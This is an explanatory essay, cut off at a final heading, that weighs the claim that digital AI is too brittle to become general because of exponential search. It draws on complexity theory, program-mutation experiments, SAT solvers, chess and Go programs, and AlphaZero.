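# Are digital computers too brittle for general AI? The argument from exponential search

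## What is the claim about brittle computers and exponential search?

The argument from exponential search is an objection to the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) on digital computers can become general, meaning able to handle roughly the range of situations that people handle. A digital computer stores information as discrete symbols, usually 0s and 1s, and changes them by following a program. According to the objection, such a machine handles the situations its makers prepared it for well and others badly, because handling a new situation requires searching an exponentially growing number of possibilities. No single author has set out the whole argument, but computer scientists, philosophers, roboticists and quantum physicists have put forward parts of it since the 1970s, often for different purposes.

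The critics usually call this failure brittleness, meaning a sharp loss of performance after a small or unfamiliar change in the input, the task or the system itself.

### Two senses of brittleness

"Brittle" covers two different faults. One is in programs, where changing a single instruction in working code may cause a crash or nonsense output rather than slightly worse performance. Conrad and Zauner (2003), in *Conformation-Based Computing*, attribute this to the compactness of programs. Sussman (2007), in *Building Robust Systems*, makes the related complaint that a small change in what people need from software often requires a large change in the software.

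The other fault occurs in trained models, which are programs whose behaviour comes largely from examples. Developers supply, say, a million labelled photographs, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. The training distribution is the range and frequency of the situations behind those examples. An input is out-of-distribution if inputs of its kind were absent from the examples or very rare in them, as a snowstorm would be for a driving system trained only on sunny, dry roads. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), an essay on the field's record of overconfidence, defines brittleness in this sense as "unpredictable errors when facing situations that differ from the training data". *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) traces the complaint to the expert systems of the 1980s, which were built from specialists' rules rather than trained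 on examples, and which failed on problems just beyond those specialists' field.

A system can break when its internal workings are changed and still handle unfamiliar inputs, or the reverse. Changing one instruction in a calculator's program may make it get every sum wrong, yet the unaltered program correctly adds pairs of numbers that nobody has typed before. A neural network, the kind of trained model behind most current AI, may tolerate small changes to many of its internal numbers and still misclassify an unusual photograph. So even if programs break when people edit them, that does not show that trained models fail on unfamiliar inputs.

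It also matters whether the complaint is about actual failures or missing guarantees. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the second complaint, that most machine learning systems are only guaranteed to perform well if the training and test distributions are identical. Testing is needed to find out how badly a given system does when they differ.

### Search spaces and exponential growth

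Suppose a lamp is controlled by a panel of yes/no switches and lights only for certain combinations of settings. Each added switch doubles the number of combinations, so twenty switches give 2^20, or 1,048,576. A computer that tests a billion combinations a second can try them all in about a millisecond. Three hundred switches give about 2 × 10^90 combinations. The usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is around 10^80, so no machine could even list every combination.

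A method's search space is the set of all candidate answers, plans or programs among which it must find a good one. Growth is exponential when each element added to a problem multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor. Exponential growth that comes from combining the parts of a problem is called combinatorial explosion. In polynomial growth, the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The table compares exponential and polynomial growth at a billion steps a second.

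| Switches (n) | Steps if cost is n³ | Time | Steps if cost is 2^n | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,000 | 8 microseconds | about 1 million | 1 millisecond |
| 60 | 216,000 | 0.2 milliseconds | about 10^18 | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 million | 1 millisecond | about 10^30 | 40 trillion years |
| 300 | 27 million | 27 milliseconds | about 10^90 | more than 10^73 years |

Faster hardware helps little with the problems in the right-hand columns. A machine a thousand times as fast can handle a problem ten times the size if the number of steps grows as n³, but only ten more switches if it grows as 2^n.

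Computer scientists sort problems by these growth rates. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time, and such problems are usually called "tractable". The class NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. Suppose the lamp lights when the switches satisfy a list of rules, each of the form "switch 3 is on, or switch 7 is off, or switch 12 is on". Checking one setting takes a single pass through the list, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that finds a working setting for every list that has one. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most specialists think that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

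A huge search space does not by itself make a search long, because a method may be able to rule out most of the space without visiting it. If each rule names only two switches, for example, a known method settles the question in polynomial time, although the panel still has 2^n settings. NP-hardness describes the worst case, the hardest instance at a given size, which may be unlike anything that turns up in practice. It also does not strictly imply exponential time. A running time of 2^√n steps outgrows every polynomial but is still far below 2^n, and at 100 switches it is 1,024 steps.

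### The argument in five steps

With these terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. Digital AI fails on unfamiliar inputs.
2. Handling unfamiliar inputs requires either a search through the possibilities or training examples that cover them.
3. The cost of that search or coverage grows exponentially.
4. Digital machines cannot avoid the cost.
5. AI on digital machines is therefore limited, and will not become general.

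The list is a reconstruction, and different authors accept different parts of it. The first premise has the widest support. For example, the textbook Deep Learning with Python uses it as a heading in its discussion of what deep learning cannot do.

The closest match to the full chain comes from robotics. *The edge AI wall* (Tileubay, 2026) considers a robot that chooses among A actions at each step and plans L steps ahead, which gives A^L possible sequences. With ten actions, five steps give 100,000 sequences, ten steps give ten billion, and twenty steps give 10^20, the figure Tileubay uses for avoiding collisions among several moving agents. He concludes that robots would face this limit even with practically unlimited onboard computing. The article is an opinion piece supporting his own remedy, software that discards unpromising branches before the robot spends time on them. He reports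 that in simulations it shrank the search space by a factor of 8 to 11, which allows about one more step of planning at ten actions per step. His figures also count sequences of actions, many of which bring a robot to the same spot, so a planner that records each spot once has far less to examine. Since the remedy would run on an ordinary digital computer, Tileubay does not hold the fourth premise in its strict form.

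An article on Mind Matters (2023), a website sceptical of human-level AI, describes the exponential explosion as inescapable because everything a computer deals with is a string of symbols. One decimal digit gives 10 numbers, two give 100, and three give 1,000. The counting is right, but the conclusion does not follow. A computer adds two 1,000-digit numbers column by column, in roughly 1,000 steps, without going through the 10^1000 strings of that length.

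Other writers reach the same conclusion or a similar one through different arguments. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AI equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible because nobody can model a complex system like the brain in a form that a computer can run. Their core argument does not involve search costs. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a self-published monograph, accepts that large models already handle an enormous variety of tasks, but argues that they are limited by a fixed structure they cannot change to suit a problem. The roboticist Suzanne Gildert told Orban, in *Quantum Consciousness in AIs and Robots*, that robots need consciousness to deal with situations outside their training, and did not appeal to exponential search. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, do claim that conventional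 computers face exponential costs, but on particular problems such as factoring large numbers rather than on unfamiliar situations in general.

### Three costs that people call exponential

Part of the argument's appeal may come from the word "exponential", which its proponents apply to at least three different quantities.

A machine has to take search steps each time it acts. The robot's search through A^L sequences is one example. Another is the search that James Lighthill complained about in his 1973 report on AI research. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) restates his complaint as a search tree with b^d positions for b choices at each of d moves.

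Developers have to supply training examples before anyone uses the system. If scenes can differ in n yes/no respects, there are 2^n kinds of scene, and a training set needs at least that many examples to include every kind. Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu made this case for computer vision in *Deep Nets* (2018). Statisticians call the general problem the curse of dimensionality, because the number of examples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with the number of input variables. How much this matters depends on whether a learner has to cover the space. Suppose that exactly one of the twenty switches in the earlier example controls the lamp. A learner that starts from this assumption can turn on half of the remaining candidates at each trial and identify the right switch in five trials. A learner that assumes nothing about how the settings relate to each other would have to try all 1,048,576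 settings. A learning method's inductive bias is the set of built-in preferences, such as this assumption, that lead it to some generalisations over others.

Computation per unit of improvement measures how much computation developers need to make each generation of models better than the last. The science writer Chown (2026), in *AI and Quantum Computers*, calls an exponential increase in computing power for an incremental gain an unmistakable sign of a technology that "has hit the buffers". The remark accompanies slides from a talk and comes with no data. Whether the increase counts as exponential also depends on how improvement is measured. Suppose a model's error falls in proportion to the computation raised to the power −0.1. Each halving of the error then takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as much computation. The computation therefore grows exponentially with the number of halvings, but only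 polynomially with one over the error, as its tenth power.

Evidence about one of these computational requirements is weak evidence about the others. A proof that a planning problem is NP-hard does not establish how many photographs a vision system needs, and a model that takes a lot of compute to train may not need to search when processing a new input.

### What would count against each step

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, reported that the performance of deep neural networks falls off only gradually as inputs move away from the training distribution, at a rate sometimes comparable to that of humans. If so, the premise that digital AI fails on unfamiliar inputs is much weaker. Lohn added that such systems were unreliable even on familiar inputs. The best image classifiers of 2020 erred more than once in a hundred attempts, whereas a system that processes ten images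 a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to reach even the lowest aviation safety level he lists. Some failures that critics attribute to unfamiliar inputs may therefore be ordinary errors. The premise is also hard to test fairly, because the tester has to know what was in the training data.

Strong evidence against the second premise would be a system that handles new cases by a general rule, without a long search or an example close to each case. The calculator does this for addition. It is still unknown how much of perception, language and planning has such rules, and whether a model can learn them.

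Researchers can test whether the computation needed grows exponentially by making a problem larger step by step and measuring the computation used on instances like those met in practice, accepting good answers as well as perfect ones. They can also test whether this growth causes the brittleness. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* offers another cause, shortcut learning, in which a model picks up statistical associations that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. If exponential growth is the cause, failures should multiply as a situation gains interacting parts, whereas if shortcuts are the cause, removing the misleading association from the training examples should help without much more computation. *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2019) gives some reason to distinguish brittleness from exponential growth, because it lists brittleness as a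 limitation of both learning systems and systems that reason with explicit symbols, but combinatorial explosion only for the symbolic ones.

Evidence that digital machines can avoid exponential search would undermine the fourth premise. So would evidence that brains and analog devices face it too, because being digital would then not explain the problem. *Why AI cannot innovate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asserts that people can pick out good options among many bad ones, by a mechanism nobody understands, and that computers cannot. A program that learned to do this through training would refute the claim about computers, even if nobody could explain how it worked.

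The conclusion could be true even if every premise were false. Landgrebe and Smith, for example, argue for it on different grounds. A digital system that matched people across a wide range of tasks unfamiliar to both would be direct evidence against it. This would hold even if the system occasionally failed, because people also fail in unfamiliar situations.

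## Are digital machines fragile by nature?

The idea that brittleness comes from digital machines themselves owes much to Michael Conrad, a computer scientist at Wayne State University who wanted to build computers from biological molecules. He set out his argument in a 1988 book chapter, "The price of programmability", and later restated it with his colleague Klaus-Peter Zauner. The argument concerns changes to a program, not unfamiliar inputs.

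### Conrad's trade-off

Conrad held that a system cannot be highly programmable, efficient and evolvable all at once. He called a system evolvable if it can acquire new abilities through small random changes, as organisms do.

The argument starts from the premise that programmers must know in advance what each part of a machine will do. The parts must therefore follow what *From Prescriptive Programming of Solid-State Devices* calls a fixed, finite user manual. A logic gate, for instance, must give the same output for the same inputs whatever the gates around it are doing, so engineers suppress most of the ways the parts could influence one another.

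Conrad and Zauner estimate how much efficiency this loses. A system of n particles has up to n² possible interactions. If each part accepts only a fixed number of inputs, C, the machine uses at most C × n of these interactions, or a fraction C/n. With a million parts and three inputs each, that is three interactions in every million. A machine that carries out one instruction at a time uses even fewer. But the estimate counts all possible interactions, and many of them might be useless for any given problem.

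Suppose a computer has to answer a yes/no question about images of 10 × 10 black or white pixels. There are 2^100 such images, or about 10^30, so a complete table of answers would fill more than 10^20 gigabytes. Any program that people can write is far shorter than the table, so each bit of it helps to fix a vast number of answers. Conrad and Zauner infer that such programs are brittle, in that changing a single bit will in general have radical effects. For example, if a program answers yes when every pixel is black, replacing "every" with "any" changes the answer for every image except the all-black one and the all-white one.

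Such jumps hinder evolution, which needs a route on which each small step is survivable. Conrad (1990) calculated in *The geometry of evolution* that if a mutation has a probability of one in 10^10, a route that requires two mutations at the same moment is about 10^10 times slower than one that allows them one at a time. He thought that organisms keep the single-step routes open by having many redundant parts that interact weakly. In a protein, for example, one amino acid can often replace a similar one without spoiling the folded shape, but a compact program lacks this kind of redundancy.

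But a compact program is not necessarily fragile. If a program answers yes when at least 50 of the 100 pixels are black, changing 50 to 51 alters about 10^29 answers. That is only 8% of the table, and the altered program would do nearly the same job for many purposes. Ordinary programs are also much longer than they need to be. They repeat checks, store values that nothing reads again and carry out steps whose order does not matter. Langdon, a computer scientist who keeps a bibliography of work on evolving programs, noted that Conrad's 1988 chapter seems to ignore the possibility of neutral mutations, which are changes that do no harm.

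The exponential quantity in the argument also arises for non-digital machines. Conrad and Zauner (1998), in *DNA as a vehicle for the self-assembly model of computing*, proposed a device that would classify patterns through changes in the shape of DNA. With n yes/no inputs, there are 2^n patterns and 2^(2^n) ways of sorting them into two groups. They conceded that adapting a classifier to an arbitrary grouping is intractable for any known model of computation, which includes their own device.

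In the 2003 text they also conceded that a programmable machine could in principle simulate a flexible, evolvable system, as long as the mutations alter the simulated system and leave the underlying program alone. They still objected that the simulation would take so much computation that, in practice, it would severely limit how evolvable the system could be.

### Fragility as a design habit

Sussman's essay on robust systems describes software that needs large changes whenever its task changes slightly. He blames designers, who build each piece of software to do one narrow job very well and leave no room for that job to change. He does not think engineered systems have to be brittle. His counterexamples include the Internet, which grew from a small network to a global one, and the text editor Emacs, which users have kept extending as computers changed.

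His remedies come partly from biology. Organisms have spare capacity, such as a second kidney, and several different ways of meeting the same need, such as getting energy from fats or carbohydrates. Software could have both. For example, he suggests letting programmers extend addition and multiplication to new kinds of quantity, so that an old program written for numbers also works on algebraic symbols. The risk is that a program that relies on a × b being equal to b × a will give wrong answers for matrices. He accepts this risk, and even objects to the rule that engineers must prove a component correct for a situation before anyone may use it there. He argues that an autopilot should try to fly an aircraft that is damaged in a way its designer never imagined.

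Sussman developed the theme in a 2021 book with Chris Hanson, *Software Design for Flexibility*. According to a 2022 review on wozniak.ca, they recommend "additive programming", in which programmers add to existing functions instead of altering them.

He also proposes letting a procedure offer a second answer if the first doesn't suit the rest of the computation. A program with many such choices may have to try their combinations, which he calls "potentially deadly exponential searches". To limit this, he suggests recording which choices contributed to each result, so that the program revisits only the relevant ones. Flexibility does require extra computation, but how much depends on how well the program searches. The essay gives examples but no measurements, so it doesn't show how fragile existing software is.

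### Experiments on working programs

Researchers can measure fragility by damaging programs at random and counting how many still work. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, did this with 22 programs, including the search tool grep and the compression program bzip2. They made one change per altered program, copying, deleting or swapping randomly chosen statements or the lower-level instructions that the processor runs. They changed only code that at least one test ran, because tests cannot detect damage to code they do not run. A change counted as harmless if the altered program still passed all its tests.

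On average, 36.8% of the mutations were harmless. Poor tests might have missed the damage, so the researchers compared programs with tests of very different quality.

| Programs | Share of the code that the tests run | Harmless mutations, average | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sorting programs | 100% | 26.7% | 21.2% |
| Four standard programs from testing research | 82–96% | 29.8% | 21.2% |
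| Fourteen production programs | 38% on average | 43.7% | 22.1% |

Weak tests probably inflate the figure for production software, but more than a fifth of the mutations did no detectable harm even where the tests were thorough. Schulte and colleagues also examined by hand 35 harmless variants of a simple sorting program and found that all still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the blank space they printed, and ten only in internal values that did not affect the result.

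The harmless changes could also accumulate. The researchers started with a sorting program of fewer than 200 instructions, applied one random mutation after another, and discarded every variant that failed. They ended with 100 working versions, each 250 mutations away from the original. In another experiment, they planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and produced 5,000 harmless variants of each program, without using any test that could reveal the bugs. For eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to fix a bug. Conrad's argument gives little reason to expect even this modest kind of evolvability. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) repeated the basic experiment in another language with a different tool and reached the same conclusion about robustness.

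Spinellis, Karakoidas and Louridas got a less flattering result in *Comparative Language Fuzz Testing*. They introduced errors resembling typing mistakes into short programs in ten languages, for instance by replacing a character or raising a number by one. Only 18,256 of the 261,667 altered programs, or 7%, still produced the right output. About two-thirds failed to compile, meaning that the software that translates or checks a program rejected them. Another 16% ran to the end but gave wrong output, which is more worrying because people may not notice. They also mention a case from the American space programme in the Project Mercury years, in which a full stop in place of a comma made a working program too inaccurate for longer orbital flights.

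The type of change explains much of the gap between 7% and 36.8%. A random character usually breaks a language's grammar, while moving a whole statement often leaves it intact. Among the altered programs that compiled, 20% gave the right output, which is close to the lowest results of Schulte and colleagues. Rejection by the compiler is also partly a safety feature. Spinellis and colleagues would like a language in which every small slip stops a program from compiling, because a program that doesn't run does less damage than one that runs and gives wrong answers.

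Faults that occur while a program is running often disappear too. The Shape of Code's *percolation of the impact of coding mistakes through a program* (2023) cites a study by Cho in which more than 80% of the bits flipped by radiation had no detectable effect on what programs did. Adding one to an intermediate result often makes no difference either. Computation discards information as it goes. If the next step only checks whether a total exceeds 100, totals of 57 and 58 give the same result.

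The share of harmless changes ranges from 7% to over 80%, depending on what is changed and how. Conrad was right that many small changes ruin a program, and most did in the mutation experiments. But the results do not support a general law that digital programs must fail when altered.

### Circuits with many equivalents

Programs reflect the habits of the people who write them, so it is useful to study digital logic that nobody designed. In *The evolvability of programmable hardware*, Raman and Wagner (2010) simulated circuits of 16 logic gates with four inputs and four outputs, modelled on a commercial chip whose wiring users can change. About 10^45 such circuits are possible. Two circuits count as neighbours if they differ in one gate or one connection.

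In a typical circuit, more than half of the neighbours computed the same function. Unused gates explained part of this, but circuits were also robust when Raman and Wagner counted only changes to gates used in the computation. They then took 1,000 circuits, each computing a different function, and altered them step by step, keeping only changes that preserved the function. After 2,000 steps the circuits had moved, on average, 98% of the greatest possible distance from their starting points, and many had nothing in common with the original design.

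These chains of equivalent circuits, or neutral networks, also lead to new functions. After as few as six changes to a circuit, more than two-thirds of the functions its neighbours computed were not computed by any neighbour of the original. This is the kind of single-step route that Conrad thought programmable systems lacked. Raman and Wagner sampled only a tiny fraction of the circuits, and they did not know whether the pattern holds for circuits with thousands or millions of gates. *Robustness to Faults Promotes Evolvability* describes work by Hu and colleagues on a much smaller case, covering all 2^28 circuits with two inputs, four gates and one output. These circuits form 16 networks, one for each possible function, and any circuit can be turned into any other in its network through a series of single changes that preserve its function.

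Similar effects appear in Avida, a system in which short self-copying programs mutate, compete and evolve inside a simulated computer. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* reports that differences in robustness lasted for thousands of generations there. In a simple environment, the robust programs benefited from being more evolvable before less robust ones could displace them. The researchers could not tell whether this would also happen in a more complex environment.

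### What discreteness is good for

Digital signals resist noise better than analog ones, which represent a quantity by a continuously varying voltage or current. Suppose a chip represents 0 by a low voltage and 1 by a high one. A gate accepts a somewhat inaccurate low voltage as 0 and outputs a cleaner one. As Sussman points out, the outputs are always better than the inputs have to be. An analog chain has no such correction. If each stage adds a random error of 1%, the typical error after 10,000 stages is as large as the signal, because random errors grow with the square root of the number of stages.

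Discrete symbols also make it easy to correct mistakes. If each stored bit has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, storing three copies and taking the majority reduces that chance to about three in a million, because at least two copies must fail. This assumes the failures are independent. Practical error-correcting codes give similar protection with fewer extra bits.

Biology also relies on discreteness. Conrad and Zauner argue that molecular computing is reliable because a protein has a precise sequence of amino acids and discrete energy levels. The genetic code is also discrete. Its 64 three-letter words stand for only about 20 amino acids, so, as Sussman notes, many single-letter mutations leave the protein unchanged. A discrete code can therefore be robust if it contains redundancy. However, error correction does not protect against a mistaken instruction, which a reliable machine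 will execute as accurately as a correct one.

### Neural networks on digital chips

A neural network is software too, but most of its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. A small change to a weight changes the total only slightly, so the network's output scores vary almost smoothly with its weights, although the final answer can flip when two scores are nearly equal.

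A simplified calculation shows why networks tolerate rounding. Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 inputs, with weights spread evenly between −1 and 1. Storing each weight in 8 bits allows 256 different values, so rounding shifts a weight by about 0.002 on average. Some errors raise the total and others lower it, so they partly cancel. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the total is about 0.4% of the total's typical size. With 4 bits, which allow only 16 values, it is about 7%.

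The same reasoning applies to pruning, in which engineers delete the smallest weights. Deleting the smallest tenth of the weights in this example changes the total by about 3%, and deleting the smallest half changes it by about 35%, enough that the network might need further training. Real weights are not spread evenly, and errors pass through many layers, so engineers must measure the effect on each model. They rely on this tolerance of small errors when they run large language models with 8 or 4 bits per weight instead of the 16 common in training.

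In some cases, however, a single flipped bit can do serious damage. In the standard 32-bit format for numbers, some bits hold the digits and others hold the exponent, which sets the scale. If a fault flips the last digit bit of a weight of 0.5, the weight changes by 0.00000006. If it flips the highest exponent bit, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10^38. Unless something limits the result, the product of that weight and its input swamps everything else in the unit's total and corrupts the layers that depend on it. Storing weights as 8-bit whole numbers limits the damage, because a single flipped bit can shift a weight by at most about half of its range.

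Networks may also depend on some weights much more than others. If most of the signal passes through one weight, losing it can disable a model that would survive the random loss of thousands of others. The average effect of random damage is therefore a poor guide to the effect of deliberate damage, because an attacker can look for the bits that matter most.

Conrad's argument still applies to the program that runs the network. If someone replaces an addition with a subtraction in the code that computes the totals, the output will probably be nonsense. The weights, however, belong to the simulated layer, for which Conrad and Zauner made their exception. They mention artificial neural networks as systems of rigid parts that can organise themselves but can no longer be programmed in the usual way. They concluded that such systems have no reason to keep their parts rigid, but rigid digital parts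 still suppress noise and let engineers copy a trained model exactly onto thousands of machines.

Training depends on small changes having small effects. The usual method estimates how a slight shift in each weight would change the model's error, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. If every small change had radical effects, these estimates would be useless. The success of training is therefore evidence that a digital machine can support the gradual improvement that Conrad thought programmability made so difficult, though it is not evidence that the trained model will handle unfamiliar inputs.

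Only the trade-off's claim about efficiency holds up. A processor adds two numbers with a single instruction, whereas a large language model may carry out billions of multiplications to produce each digit of the same sum. Conrad and Zauner expected this inefficiency to limit adaptation severely. But developers train models with hundreds of billions of weights on digital chips, so the extra computation has not prevented adaptation on a very large scale.

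## How do programs cope with exponential search?

The complaint that exponential growth would defeat digital AI is nearly as old as chess programs. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field's progress for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reported that the chess program of Simon and his colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. A draughts program by Arthur Samuel had done better, beating a former Connecticut champion. Samuel's program followed the possible moves and replies to a certain depth and scored the resulting positions. Dreyfus noted that this worked less well in chess, where the tree of moves grows so fast that a program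 has to cut branches at every stage.

He argued that human players sense which part of the board matters instead of working through the alternatives. He called this ability fringe consciousness and thought no digital program could have it. In his view, progress on tasks that need such abilities would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the human brain was the only existing model. This view is close to the premise that digital machines cannot avoid exponential search.

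James Lighthill, a British mathematician, extended the complaint to most of AI in his 1973 report to the agency that funded British science. He argued that programs that reason from stored facts run into a combinatorial explosion as the facts accumulate. For example, a program that tries every chain of ten facts must consider 10^20 chains if it stores 100 facts and 10^30 if it stores 1,000. *A Popperian Falsification of Artificial Intelligence* (Meyer, 2018) defended Lighthill and argued that the explosion still limited chess programs but not people. Meyer expected more and more of the best players to beat the programs.

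Simon's chess forecast came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Today's chess programs are far stronger than any human player. The tree of possible moves is as large as it was in 1965, so the programs must have found ways to avoid searching most of it.

### Pruning a game tree

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. Counting each player's turn as one move, there are 35^10 lines of play ten moves deep, or about 2.8 × 10^15. A computer that examined a billion lines a second would need 32 days to go through them.

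Alpha-beta pruning skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose a program has established that its first candidate move leads at worst to a draw. It turns to the second candidate and finds that one of the opponent's replies wins the program's queen and the game. The program can drop the second candidate without examining the other 34 replies, because a competent opponent would choose the winning one. The program still selects the same move that a full search would have selected.

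The saving is greatest if the program always happens to try the best move first. To show that a move is good, a program must consider all the opponent's replies, but it needs only one good answer to each. About half of the levels in the tree then contribute one branch instead of 35. The number of lines falls from 35^10 to just under 2 × 35^5, or about 10^8, and the search that took 32 days would take about a tenth of a second.

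A program doesn't know the best move before it searches, but it can get much of the saving from pruning by making rough guesses, such as trying captures first. Even with ideal pruning, the search still grows exponentially with depth, and a search twenty moves deep would take about two months.

Programs therefore also use heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually help but can fail. One is to stop after a set number of moves and score the position, for instance by counting the pieces. Another is to consider only moves that look plausible. If a program keeps seven moves out of 35, the number of lines ten moves deep falls to 7^10, or about 280 million. But the program will miss a winning queen sacrifice if its rule discards moves that give up the queen. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, this method speeds up the search by accepting some errors.

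### Learning from dead ends

The problem of the lamp and its three-switch rules is known as 3-SAT (SAT is short for "satisfiability"). Engineers use programs that solve such problems, called SAT solvers, to help check chip designs and software. Since the 1990s, the best solvers have relied on a technique called clause learning.

A solver starts by guessing the position of a switch and working out which other positions the rules then force. Suppose it has turned on switches 3 and 7, among many others. One rule requires that 3 is off, or 7 is off, or 12 is on. Another requires that 3 is off, or 7 is off, or 12 is off. Switch 12 would have to be both on and off, which is impossible. A simple program would undo its latest guess, and might repeat the same mistake millions of times with other switches in different positions. A clause-learning solver traces the contradiction to its cause and adds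 a new rule, that 3 or 7 must be off. This rule excludes a quarter of all settings, or about 5 × 10^89 on a panel with 300 switches. In practice, the contradiction may emerge only after a long chain of forced positions, which makes the new rule more useful.

*How Hard, Really, is SAT?* (Lipton, 2016) describes a computer proof by Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek. They showed that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, some three numbers with a² + b² = c² must share a colour. There are about 10^2355 ways to colour these numbers, but their solver ruled them all out in about two days on 800 processor cores. They first divided the problem into many easier cases and then ran a clause-learning solver on each.

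Such solvers are still slow on some problems that people find easy. A person sees at once that 101 pigeons cannot each have one of 100 holes to themselves. A standard clause-learning solver needs exponentially many steps to prove this, because it reasons about one pigeon and one hole at a time and cannot count. If a programmer adds the ability to count, the problem becomes easy. Both versions run on the same digital machine, so the exponential number of steps came from the solver's way of reasoning.

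Programs can also search at random. In 1999 Uwe Schöning published a method for 3-SAT that starts from a random setting, picks a rule that the setting breaks, and flips one of the three switches in that rule at random. If a working setting exists, at least one of those three switches must differ from its position in that setting, so each flip has at least a one in three chance of moving closer. With n switches, the method restarts from a new random setting after 3n flips without success, and it needs roughly (4/3)^n attempts, even in the worst case. For 100 switches, that is about 3 × 10^12 attempts of 300 flips each, which would take eleven days at a billion flips a second, whereas trying every setting would take 40 trillion years. The method cannot prove that no working setting exists, but each failed attempt makes it less likely that one does.

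### Why hard problems have easy instances

SAT solvers are often very efficient in practice, but some practical instances still take them exponential time, according to the lecture notes *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* (Vassilevska Williams and Williams, 2024).

This is compatible with NP-hardness, which describes only the worst case. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, a mathematician shows how to translate every problem in NP into instances of it. The translated instances may be intricate in ways that chip designs and delivery schedules are not.

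Randomly generated lists of rules show how much difficulty can vary within one problem. The hardest random lists tend to have close to 4.3 rules per switch, where a working setting is about as likely to exist as not. With far fewer rules per switch, many settings usually work, and a solver soon finds one. With far more, the solver reaches contradictions after fewer guesses. Practical problems also have structure that random ones lack. For example, most parts in a chip design connect to only a few others, so a solver can reuse its conclusions about one part.

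However, the typical instances of some problems are hard too. Cryptographers look for such problems because a code that is hard to break only in rare cases would leave most messages unprotected. We therefore can't infer from worst-case hardness whether the instances that an AI system meets will be hard. To apply a hardness theorem to brittleness, a critic would have to show that unfamiliar situations resemble the hard instances. A driving system in its first snowstorm has a difficult problem, but nothing suggests that this problem resembles a worst-case list of rules.

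### Settling for a good answer

Often a nearly perfect answer is good enough. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) recounts how Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. The number of possible routes has about 99,000 digits. His method repeatedly cuts a few links in a route and reconnects the pieces to make it shorter, so it examines only a tiny fraction of the possible routes.

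Helsgaun's route was 855,597 units long. By June 2003 researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was at most 69 units, or less than 0.01%, too long. Proving that it was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years' work by a single computer. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that by 2007 researchers had found a route through a larger set of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the optimum.

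Some problems may still take exponential time in the worst case even if people will accept an approximate answer. A random setting of the switches obeys seven-eighths of the three-switch rules on average, because only one of the eight combinations of three switches breaks a given rule. But mathematicians have shown that guaranteeing any fixed margin above seven-eighths is NP-hard, even for lists where some setting obeys all the rules.

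AI systems can also devise heuristics themselves. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* describes a 2025 contest on difficult optimisation problems. The model worked for ten hours without help, and only one human finished ahead of it.

### Learned guidance in Go and chess

Go was harder for programs than chess. A typical position offers about 250 moves, which gives nearly 10^24 lines ten moves deep, and the stone count is a poor guide to who is winning. In the 2000s programmers made progress by sampling. A program would play many random games from a position to the end and estimate the position's value by the share it won. After 1,000 games, the margin of error on that share is about three percentage points, no matter how many games are possible. But a position that wins against random play may lose against good play, so these programs remained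 well below the best professionals.

AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in 2016. It added neural networks to the sampling. One network, trained at first on games between strong human players, assigned a probability to each possible move, which reduced the number of moves to examine. Another estimated the chance of winning from a position, which reduced how far ahead the program had to look. If a network concentrates the search on three moves out of 250 at each turn, the number of lines ten moves deep falls from nearly 10^24 to 59,049.

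AlphaZero, its 2017 successor, learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from the rules alone, by playing against itself. In each cycle of its search, the program follows moves that have scored well so far, or that the network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried, until it reaches a position it hasn't examined before. It then runs the network to get move probabilities and an estimate of the outcome, and uses the estimate to update the scores of the moves that led there. After many cycles, it plays the move it has examined most often. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the moves that the search examined most and the eventual winner. Search thus improves the network's predictions, which makes later searches more effective.

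AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, then the leading conventional program. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero did much more computation on each position, so it may not have used less computing power overall, but it clearly used a far smaller share of its computation on bad moves.

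This is strong evidence against Dreyfus's view that a digital program could not learn where to look. It also refutes, at least for board games, the claim in *Why AI cannot innovate* that people can pick out good options among many bad ones and computers cannot. But board games are a favourable case, because the rules never change and the program can simulate every move perfectly. AlphaZero also played tens of millions of practice games of chess. Learned guidance can also be wrong about positions unlike those in training, and people have since used unusual play to beat very strong Go programs.

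### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

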